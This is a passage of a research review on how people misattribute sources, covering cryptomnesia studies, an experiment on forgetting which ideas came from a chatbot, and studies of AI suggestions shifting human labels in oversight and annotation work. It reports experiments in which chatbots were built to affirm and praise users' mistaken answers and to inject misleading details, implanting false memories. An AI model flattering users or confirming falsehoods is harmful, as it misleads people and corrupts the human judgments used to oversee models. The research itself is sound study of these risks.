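People also plagiarise more from sources they respect, but only on one of the two tests. In a 1999 study by Bink, Marsh and colleagues, people heard proposals for reducing traffic accidents. The experimenters credited some to town planners and others to students, and switched these labels between participants so that the proposals themselves couldn't explain the results. Elliman reports that people later offered 13% of the planners' proposals as new ideas of their own, and 8% of the students'. This difference disappeared when people had to think of an implication of each proposal as they heard it. One explanation is that people normally think harder about what an expert says, and that the task made them think equally hard about every proposal.

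Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, tested credibility and improvement together. Each participant's partner secretly worked for the experimenters and claimed to be a master's student in either health or environmental science. The partner gave the same ideas in either role. Participants repeated more of the supposed expert's ideas in the generate-new task, but expertise made no difference when they tried to recall their own ideas. Improvement increased claiming errors in recall but had no effect on the generate-new task.

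Perfect and Stark found the same division in 2008 with the quality of ideas. They rated the group's ideas at random but told people that the ratings came from judges. In the recall-own task, the number of improvements people had made predicted their errors, but the ratings did not. In the generate-new task, people repeated ideas rated "excellent" more often than those rated "satisfactory", even though they hadn't worked on either.

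A plausible reason is that people discard weak ideas when they are inventing something. They are less likely to discard an idea that judges or an expert have endorsed, and if they don't recognise it as old, they put it forward as new. People who are trying to recall their own ideas don't need to judge whether those ideas were good. Ordinary deference doesn't explain the effect, since the experimenters had asked for ideas that nobody had yet suggested, and anyone knowingly repeating the expert would have been breaking the rules. For raters, this suggests that trust in a model could matter most when they have to produce something new, such as an objection or a test question.

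### Giving ideas away

For many years, researchers asked people to recall only their own ideas. This could reveal claiming errors but not giving-away errors, in which people credit their own ideas to someone else, so the research made people seem prone to unintentional plagiarism. Hollins and colleagues tested for both errors. They had pairs take turns producing words, then asked them to recall either their own words or their partner's. The table shows how much of each list came from the wrong person.

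| Test | Delay | Own list: share that was the partner's | Partner's list: share that was one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists, words beginning with given letters | 3 minutes | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| One list only, categories | 1 day | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| One list only, categories | 1 week | 13.4% | 30.6% |
| Both lists side by side | 1 day | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Both lists side by side | 1 week | 12.1% | 19.4% |
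| One list, with a column for everything else | 1 day | 5.2% | 12.7% |
| One list, with a column for everything else | 1 week | 16.0% | 23.7% |

Giving-away errors made up the larger share in every comparison, although the difference was small when people sorted both sets of words after only a day. People remember what they produced better than what they heard, so their own words come to mind when they try to recall their partner's. They are also less strict about what they credit to a partner than to themselves. When a word that neither person had said came to mind, people were much more likely to put it on their partner's list than on their own, as if anything they couldn't place must have come from the other person.

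This is good evidence against vanity as the reason people claim ideas, but it doesn't show that they rarely claim other people's. Lists of a partner's words are short, so the same number of mistakes makes up a larger share of them. Hollins and colleagues also calculated the proportion of words recalled from each person that ended up on the wrong list. When people filled in both lists after a week, they misplaced 17.2% of their own words and 22.1% of their partner's, a difference too small to be reliable. The two errors wouldn't cancel out in feedback data, because a rater who credits their own idea to a model may needlessly leave it out, while a rater who claims a model's idea adds it to the data as a human's.

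The balance between the errors also varies with the task. Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, had 35 people take turns with a partner forming letters and shapes with their bodies. A day later, about 22% of the actions that people performed as their own were their partner's, and about 24% of those they performed as their partner's were their own. In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?* describes an experiment by Hyman and colleagues (2014) that found a self-centred bias when people studied lists of words alone, recalled them in pairs and then said where each word had come from.

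In the experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks, people who had produced a larger share of the group's ideas claimed more of the others' ideas and credited fewer of their own to others. This makes sense if people who can't remember where an idea came from guess the likelier source. Raters read far more ideas from models than they contribute, so when they are unsure, they might guess that an idea came from a model. This would protect the data, but only if raters thought to ask themselves where the idea came from.

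Improving an idea may remove that protection. In the 2009 experiment with the supposed expert, giving-away errors were more common than claiming errors for ideas left alone, but claiming errors were more common for ideas that people had improved. Hollins and colleagues warn against relying heavily on this reversal, because the study also varied the partner's expertise. The reversal does fit the explanation of the improvement effect, since working on another person's idea produces the evidence that people use to recognise their own. It is also unclear how often either error happens outside the laboratory, because the setting was artificial. Hollins and colleagues note in The Psychologist that people in ordinary life seldom take turns producing answers while knowing that someone will test their memory, and that their participants may not have cared who first thought of an answer such as a kitchen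 utensil.

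## Do people misremember AI output as their own?

Most research on unconscious plagiarism involves people who trade ideas with one another. Zindulka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a chatbot and, as far as they knew, were the first to apply the source monitoring framework to work with generative AI. Their participants wrote rather than rated, but like raters, they read a model's ideas and put them into their own words.

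### The AI Memory Gap experiment

The 184 participants were adults recruited online in the US and UK, and most used AI tools at least several times a week. Each worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans or help older patients remember their medicines. They entered five ideas per problem, each one to three words long, and then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. They used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone produced all four combinations of idea and sentence, with each part made either alone or with the chatbot. When using the chatbot, people could only paste in its text and delete parts of it, and when working alone, they could not paste anything.

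About six days later they took a test that few of them expected. They saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they remembered working on each one. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support.

People recognised an estimated 97.6% of the items they had made entirely alone and 87.9% of those made with AI at both stages. The table shows how well they remembered the sources of the items they recognised. The "called own" columns are calculated from the accuracy figures.

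| Idea from | Sentence from | Idea source correct | Idea called own | Sentence source correct | Sentence called own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 62.3% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 20.7% | 89.2% | 10.8% |

When people had written their own sentence about an AI idea, they later called the idea their own 62% of the time. If they had only forgotten the source and guessed evenly, they would have been right half the time, so something must have pushed them towards the wrong answer.

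The "idea called own" column suggests that people judged whose idea it was partly by who had written the sentence. When they had written the sentence themselves, they called 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the AI's ideas their own. When the AI had written the sentence, they claimed only 64% of their own ideas. Who wrote the sentence therefore affected their answers about as much (28 points) as whose idea it was (30 points). The source of the idea had a smaller effect, about 10 points, on their answers about who had written the sentence.

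### Memory or inference?

The experiment's main weakness is that the test showed people the sentence but not the original idea. Someone who recognised a sentence as their own writing could reasonably have inferred that the idea was theirs too. That would still be a mistake about the source, but it would not mean that the idea felt like their own. A rater who recalls a model's claim while writing a new reference answer has no old sentence to infer this from.

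But inference can't be the full explanation. If people had given the same answer about the idea as about the sentence, they would have been right about only 21% of the AI ideas they had written up themselves and 20% of their own ideas that the AI had written up. They were right about 38% and 64%, so they must also have remembered something about the ideas.

Another possible explanation is that writing a sentence about an idea resembles improving it. In Perfect and Stark's experiments, improving one another's ideas made people claim more of them as their own. The two explanations predict similar results here but imply different risks for rating. If developing an idea makes it feel like one's own, a rater who has rephrased a model's explanation could reuse it weeks later without suspecting where it came from. If people infer the source from the wording, the risk is greatest when raters look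 back over their own text and try to say which parts came from a model. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by showing people only the ideas at the test, without the sentences written about them.

Some of the errors may also have been partly correct. The experiment recorded whether people had used the chatbot, not who had first thought of the idea. Someone could have typed a half-formed idea into the chat and pasted back the chatbot's tidier version. If they later said they had come up with the idea alone, that would have counted as an error. The experiment also had no group that worked with a human partner, so we don't know whether people confuse their ideas with a chatbot's more than with another person's.

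### Separating memory from guessing

The accuracy figures reflect both memory and guessing. A person who says "mine" whenever they are unsure will be right about all of their own ideas, including those they don't remember having. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that treats each answer as the result of a series of steps and estimates the probability of each step.

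A person recognises a sentence they worked on with probability d. If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability s and answer correctly. If they have forgotten the source, they guess "AI" with probability β and "own" with probability 1 − β. If they never worked on the sentence, they mistakenly say they did with probability f, and then guess a source in the same way.

The researchers fitted one tree to the answers about ideas and another to the answers about sentences. Recognition was the same in both (d = 0.86 and f = 0.29), but the other two values differed:

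| | Source memory (s) | Guess "AI" (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Sentences | 0.62 | 0.60 |

In this tree, people make a claiming error when they forget the source of an AI item and guess "own", and a giving-away error when they forget the source of their own item and guess "AI". Among recognised items, the expected rates are therefore:

Claiming errors = (1 − s) × (1 − β)

Giving-away errors = (1 − s) × β

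For ideas, this gives 0.61 × 0.57 = 35% claiming errors and 0.61 × 0.43 = 26% giving-away errors, so people are more likely to claim the AI's ideas than to give away their own. The pattern reverses for sentences, with 0.38 × 0.40 = 15% claiming errors and 0.38 × 0.60 = 23% giving-away errors.

Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people more easily mistake a bare idea for their own thought than a fluent sentence, which looks like something a chatbot would write. If raters behave the same way, they might correctly suspect that a model wrote a polished paragraph and still think they already knew the claim in it.

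For ideas, though, the bias in guessing matters much less than forgetting. If people had guessed "AI" and "own" equally often, they would still have mistakenly claimed about 30% of the AI's ideas as their own, according to the model. The bias towards "own" adds only four or five percentage points.

The reversal for sentences is also less certain than the result for ideas, because it appears only in the tree model. Averaged across the rows of the first table, people claimed about 15% of the AI's sentences as their own and credited the AI with about 15% of theirs. For ideas, the averages are about 42% and 22%, which is the same direction as in the tree model but a wider gap. The table and the tree model come from different statistical methods, so they need not match exactly.

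The tree's value for β might be misleading for two reasons. The tree assumes that people remember the sources of their own work and the AI's work equally well, so any real difference in memory would look like a bias in guessing. It also estimates β partly from sentences people had never worked on. Some of these contained invented product names, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp", and a few participants said they saw brand names as a sign of AI, which could have raised the estimate for sentences. The model also failed to reproduce how answers varied together from item to item, and Zindulka and colleagues advise treating its values as averages. An average claiming rate of 35% hides the difference between 62% for AI ideas that people had written up themselves and 21% for those the AI had written up.

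When asked how they identified the sentences, 58% of participants mentioned writing style, such as tone, grammar or British spelling. Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants must have been using memory, because they were right about 80 to 90% of the sentences, while people in other studies could tell AI text from human text only 50 to 55% of the time. This is a reasonable argument, but recognising one's own writing is probably easier than telling a stranger's writing from a machine's, so some of the 0.62 for sentences may reflect recognition of style. A rater who remembers a fact but not its wording could not use style to identify its source.

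### Confidence was a poor guide

People's confidence in their answers about ideas averaged 81 out of 100, but they were right only about two thirds of the time. Confidence was only weakly correlated with accuracy, at 0.115 for ideas and 0.218 for sentences, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For AI ideas that people had written up themselves, confidence still averaged 80, and people were not reliably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

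At the end of the test, people also estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average, they overestimated by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. For ideas, people who thought they had done well had not done significantly better than the rest.

If raters are like these participants, developers couldn't rely on them to flag the doubtful cases. Discarding answers whose source raters feel unsure about would leave most of the claiming errors in the data. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka similarly thinks students cannot realistically be expected to report from memory how they used AI in their coursework.

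### Do readers register that AI wrote something?

Raters spend much of their time reading model output without developing it. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who read facts online spontaneously remember if a person or an AI wrote them. The researchers asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and described six websites to them, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. The participants then read 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After an unrelated task, they took a surprise test in which they saw the 84 statements mixed with 42 new ones and had to identify which site, if any, each had appeared on.

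The wrong answers were also evidence of whether people remembered the type of author. Someone who read on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts might forget the site but remember that an AI wrote the statement. They would then guess one of the three AI sites, so people who remember the type of author should confuse ChatGPT with Gemini more often than with Wikipedia.

Metzger and colleagues used another processing tree to separate this kind of memory from guessing. Participants were good at telling old statements from new ones, with an estimated detection rate of 0.79. But their chance of remembering the particular site was only 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. When they had forgotten the site, their chance of remembering the type of author was 0.00 for AI and 0.12 for humans. These values imply that participants who recognised a statement from an AI site would pick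 the right site about 18% of the time, compared with 17% if they chose at random among six sites.

This doesn't show that AI authorship is especially easy to forget. Participants barely remembered any sources, and Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have paid attention to the websites. The estimate of zero also has a standard error of 0.06, so the true value could be close to the 0.12 for human authors. And the test asked people to choose among websites, with no option for something they already knew, so it measured whether they lost track of the source, not whether they then claimed the fact as their own knowledge.

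Explicit labels may not solve the problem. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the people who had seen a text labelled as AI-generated later said that it had no stated source, and only about 35% correctly named AI. Many may never have noticed the label, rather than forgetting it.

Raters differ from both groups because they know their job is to judge model output. But this knowledge protects them only if they remember they read a claim at work.

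### Knowledge from search engines and chatbots

Older evidence also suggests that people take credit for facts they looked up. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. Most compared people who answered general knowledge questions using Google with people who answered on their own. Those who had used Google rated their own memory more highly and predicted better scores on a later test without Google. When Ward gave them such a test, they did no better than those who had answered on their own. Sanchez (2022), in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, describes each experiment.

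Most of these experiments measured people's confidence in their abilities, not their memory of where particular answers came from. The participants may have noticed that they were doing well and concluded that they were knowledgeable. In one experiment that supports this explanation, Ward told some people who had worked alone that they had answered eight out of ten questions correctly. Those who believed him became as confident in their memory as the people who had used Google.

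The eighth experiment tested source memory directly. People answered 50 questions using their own knowledge, Google or Wikipedia. They then saw those questions and 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet, or had not seen it before. According to Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an article from Ward's university, Google and Wikipedia supplied the same answers, but people who had used Google were far less accurate about the source and more likely to credit themselves. Ward attributes this to Wikipedia users having to read through a page to find the answer, which reminds them that it came from outside. A chatbot that replies with a direct answer is more like Google in this respect, so people may forget just as easily that the answer came from it.

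Two of the other experiments suggest why Google has this effect. When Ward delayed the search results by 25 seconds, people were no more confident than those who worked alone. People who had to write down an answer before searching were less confident than those who simply searched. Both groups had a chance to discover that they didn't know the answer, which a fast search normally prevents.

Using Google had no effect on people's confidence after easy questions, and its effect was most consistent after questions of medium difficulty. This may be because people feel they almost know the answers to medium questions, and seeing the answer seems to confirm that feeling.

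Researchers at Aalto University found a related kind of overconfidence in a study of chatbots. Renstrom (2026) reports that people who used AI on 20 logical reasoning questions from a law school admissions test scored about three points higher than people who didn't, but overestimated their scores by about four points. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* adds that strong and weak performers overestimated by similar amounts, and that AI users scored lower on average than the AI alone. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), Robin Welsch suggests that people who leave all the thinking to the AI have little basis for judging how well they did. Welsch and his colleague Daniela Fernandes also worked on the AI Memory Gap experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

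These participants were judging a score they had achieved with AI help, and they could have overestimated it while correctly remembering which answers the AI had given. An experiment closer to Ward's eighth would have people answer some questions with a chatbot and some alone, then ask them days later which answers they had already known.

### False memories from chatbots

People can also misremember something a chatbot told them as something they saw. This is source misattribution but not cryptomnesia. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group took a memory test immediately. The others first answered 25 questions, either in a survey, with a scripted chatbot, or with a chatbot that used a language model to respond to their answers. Five of the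 questions were misleading. For example, one mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

The table shows how often people gave the false answer to the five matching questions on the memory test.

| Group | Immediately | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

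The scripted chatbot did not reliably lead to more errors than the survey, so the chat format alone made little difference. The language-model chatbot differed in its feedback, which Chan and colleagues had designed to reinforce people's mistakes. If someone agreed that there was a camera where the car had stopped, the chatbot told them that they were right, elaborated on the detail and praised their attention. An ordinary chatbot might do this less often. The gap between the language-model chatbot group and the people who had no questioning also narrowed from about 26 points to 16 over the week, because the people who had no questioning made more errors by the end of it.

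It is also unclear how many of these answers were false memories. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, which had told them their answers were correct. Some may have repeated a detail because they trusted the chatbot, without remembering a car in the video. To find out, the experimenters would have had to ask participants where each detail came from.

A later experiment is closer to rating work. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026)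 reports that people also remembered less of the correct information.

Raters who grade summaries read an article and then a model's account of it. If the summary contains an invented detail, a rater might remember it as part of the article and mark the summary as accurate. Unlike participants in a memory experiment, raters can usually check the article, but a rater who is sure they remember the detail has little reason to do so.

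Chatbots can also improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam built a chatbot that asks witnesses a brief, systematic series of questions soon after an event. People who used it remembered more in a later interview. Recalling something soon after it happens can strengthen the memory. A chatbot that asks a rater what an article said, without suggesting an answer, might therefore help them notice errors in a summary of it.

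## How far do AI suggestions move human labels?

Labelling tools often show a model's suggested answer beside the item a rater is judging. While the rater can see the suggestion, any change in the label probably comes from anchoring, deference or learning, not source misattribution. The size of the change still matters because it shows developers how much of a model's judgment can enter human data before memory has any effect.

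### Suggested tags for quotes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 online workers produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, raters decided which of 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", appeared in each of 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five raters judged each quote in each condition. A control group saw no suggestions, while three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw them already highlighted among the answer options.

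The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that raters also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Raters who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions (range across the three formats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the format with highlighted themes, so a stronger visual cue produced more unanimous acceptance. Telling raters that the tags came from AI barely changed how many they accepted or how helpful they found them. Raters also moved their labels towards suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, though less strongly.

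Researchers usually treat the majority's answer as the correct one, and majority voting magnifies small shifts in individual raters' answers. If five raters decide independently and each has a 45% chance of applying a particular theme, a majority will apply it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each rater's chance to 70%, a majority will apply it 84% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real raters agree more about some quotes than others, but it shows that majority labels can change a lot even if not every rater accepts every suggestion.

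Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as developers would, to grade the model. They calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the reference labels confirm) with recall (the share of the reference labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1, and one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9 scores 0.72. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 across the 20 themes when scored against the control group's majority labels, and 0.79 when scored against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The same change of reference raised Llama's score from 0.44 to 0.79.

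A developer who saw only the second figure would think the model was nearly ready to replace the raters. Some published checks have this weakness. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators agreed with a model's sentiment and emotion labels 70 to 80% of the time, but they could see those labels and were correcting them. The researchers tried a blind round, then showed the labels again for another 160 texts.

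Suggestions can also change the conclusions people draw from the data. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated, with four quotes. Among raters who saw GPT-4's list, it appeared 19 times and tied for second place. A health department could reach different conclusions about what persuades people depending on which set of labels it read.

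Raters with suggestions felt they understood the task better and had more confidence in their answers, but they were no faster. Raters averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's help and 54 without it, although those with help spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so they were probably still reading the quotes.

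### Were the new labels worse?

The experiment can't settle this, because reasonable people disagree about which themes a quote contains. Someone looking through 20 themes may also overlook one that clearly applies, and a suggestion is then a useful reminder.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project in which people labelled texts for what they revealed about the speaker, provides some evidence for this. When an expert reviewed the cases where annotators and a model disagreed, most of the labels the annotators had applied were right, but in many categories they had applied only about half of the labels they should have. For example, they missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, which the model caught. Omissions are likely to be overrepresented among disagreements, so these figures exaggerate how often annotators miss things overall. Annotators saw the model's labels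 only after making their own first judgments, so those labels did not influence the omissions the project counted.

Schroeder's raters should have chosen similar labels whether they saw GPT-4's suggestions or Llama's if they only needed reminding, but the two groups' labels should differ wherever the models did if raters were following whatever they saw. Questions with known answers allow a more direct test because researchers can check whether people follow a model when it is wrong.

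### Steady averages, fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items with reference answers. The items resembled oversight work, such as deciding whether a model is lying or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

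Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply choosing its top answer. In a third condition, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. Raters could edit these answers and answered the remaining questions themselves.

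| Form of help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely moved because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Raters with candidate answers gained 7.3 points on the roughly 65% of items that Sonnet got right and lost 16.1 points on the other 35%. Weighted by those shares, the gain adds 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracts 5.6, for a net fall of 0.8.

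The loss is more serious for oversight than the average suggests. Unassisted raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, compared with about 7%, by the same calculation, for raters who saw the candidate answers. A developer using labels from the second group to find Sonnet's mistakes would have found a little over half as many. On detailed unsafe plans for agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions, while raters got better at recognising safe plans.

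Offering alternatives did little to help raters avoid a wrong answer. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about which reply a person would prefer. The ranking was hidden, so they couldn't have been following it. Perhaps the wrong answer came with a better rationale, or whatever led the model to rank it first also appealed to people. With the smaller questions, raters had little left to answer for themselves. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts in advance.

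These results, which Shi and colleagues call observational, are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised experiment would provide. They recruited for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups might have differed in ability. "Where the model was wrong" also refers to answers the model gave separately, not to the advice raters saw. On two sets of questions, the separately tested models could search the web and the assistants could not. On one of these, a set of factual questions, raters who saw candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than unassisted raters, perhaps partly because the advice was poorer. Each form of help also used a different model, so the results don't show which form is safer.

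An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had a milder result. Raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came where the model was right (17.4 points). Where it was wrong, accuracy did not fall, and the 5.3-point rise was too small to be reliable. Most raters got these questions wrong unaided, so they had fewer correct answers to lose. Raters also tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was correct, which is why Shi and colleagues shuffled the order of theirs.

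### Verdicts and evidence

AI help can include a verdict, an argument for it, or just material that lets the rater decide. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated these parts in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study in which raters checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers divided the raters into ten separate groups. One group worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant was right about only 60% of them, so people had a chance to do better.

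| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably below 61.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Reliably below 61.5% |

Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the assistant was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the assistant was right without reducing it when the assistant was wrong. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points in the latter case, but that could be chance. Raters also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence score, while a bare verdict had no reliable harmful effect. Every assisted group had read warnings that the information could be misleading,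 but these evidently didn't stop raters from over-relying on a verdict that came with reasons.

Evidence no longer reliably helped once raters became more skilled. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations alone no longer made a reliable difference, and the full package of reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than those with no help. Better raters make more correct judgments that the tool can change for the worse, so a tool that helps a team at first could later reduce its accuracy. Developers would notice only if they kept testing some raters without it.

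### Doctors, assessors and translators

Many of these results come from online workers without special training, and Schroeder et al. and Xu et al. both warn that experts may respond differently. The newest study of experts suggests that knowledge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer medical questions. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer. If the aim is correct labels, these doctors should probably have the AI's help.

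When the doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, how often they kept their own answer varied with what they thought of the sources. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which sources seemed convincing. Doctors who were already unsure of their answer might have been more inclined to think the same passage supported the AI.

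This seems to conflict with Jain's finding that evidence is the safest kind of help, possibly because the doctors read each source after seeing the answer it was meant to support, while Jain's raters in the evidence group never saw a verdict. Once someone knows the answer, a passage that is merely compatible with it can look like confirmation. If so, it is safer to give raters evidence before a verdict than alongside one.

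Trained assessors also move towards a model's labels, but not all the way. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judge whether cited passages fully, partly or not at all supported an AI's sentences. Assessors working from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases, while those who could see GPT-4o's label matched it in 72%. The two groups judged different topics, which may explain some of the gap. Assessors who saw the label still found no support in 31% of cases, compared with 19% for GPT-4o, so they were applying a stricter standard than the model.

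Some of that movement may have improved the labels. Another person carefully rejudged 537 of the cases without favouring either side, and in one comparison agreed more with GPT-4o (0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are low, which suggests that the cases were hard, but the result means a developer can't treat every shift towards a model as an error.

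Reviewing a model's labels can also cost money without adding much. In the same evaluation, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, ranked the competing search systems using three sets of relevance labels: GPT-4o's alone, GPT-4o's after assessors had edited them, and labels made entirely by hand. The ranking from the edited labels was not clearly closer to the handmade ranking than the one from GPT-4o's labels alone, perhaps partly because GPT-4o's was already close.

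The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from translation. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had 21 professional translators check German translations in which a GPT-4 system had already marked possible errors. The translators could change the marks, and then scored each translation themselves. Their scores agreed with one another more closely than those of evaluators who started without marks (a correlation of 0.53 against 0.38). The translators were also much more consistent when they repeated the work two months later.

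Showing translators the same AI marks would make them agree more even if the marks were wrong, so a better test used errors that the researchers had planted and that were deliberately left unmarked in the AI's suggestions. Translators marked 71% of these errors with AI help and 56% without it, whereas blind acceptance of the AI's marks would have lowered the share they found. Perhaps the help saved them effort on ordinary errors and left more attention for the rest. But they scored the version with planted errors lower than the original less often with AI help (76% of cases) than without it (86%).

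The help also made translators harsher. They ended up with an average of 1.6 marked errors per passage, rather than 0.5, and gave lower scores. Both the assisted translators and the marking system ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 as the best, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method may favour systems that use the same model as the assistant. They suggest using two different models to mark the errors. The problem is most direct when a developer asks a model to help raters judge that model's own answers.

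### Which wrong suggestions get through?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers to find out when people correct bad suggestions. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, presented as "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

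Participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. The false explanation of how a wing lifts an aeroplane is an error of this last kind, because the sentence looks fine to someone who doesn't know the physics.

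Participants who had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. They let more errors through but also made fewer needless corrections, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, which suggests that people weren't forming a quick opinion of the AI and then relying on it.

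Participants' existing opinions of AI mattered more. People who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and were more accurate overall. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes, so scepticism itself may not be the cause. Attitudes might still help explain why labelling the tags as AI made so little difference in Schroeder's experiment, because the average would hide both effects if the label made some raters more trusting and others more suspicious.

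### The missing memory test

In all of these studies, raters answered with the AI's help on the screen or shortly after reading it. None of the researchers later asked them which tags, reasons or answers had come from the AI, so the results can't show whether any rater forgot the source. Schroeder's raters reported extra confidence, which might mean they had begun to see the suggestions as their own views, but a second opinion would make most people more confident anyway. Some of Schroeder's raters were never told that the tags came from AI, so even remembering the screen perfectly would not have told them that a model was involved.

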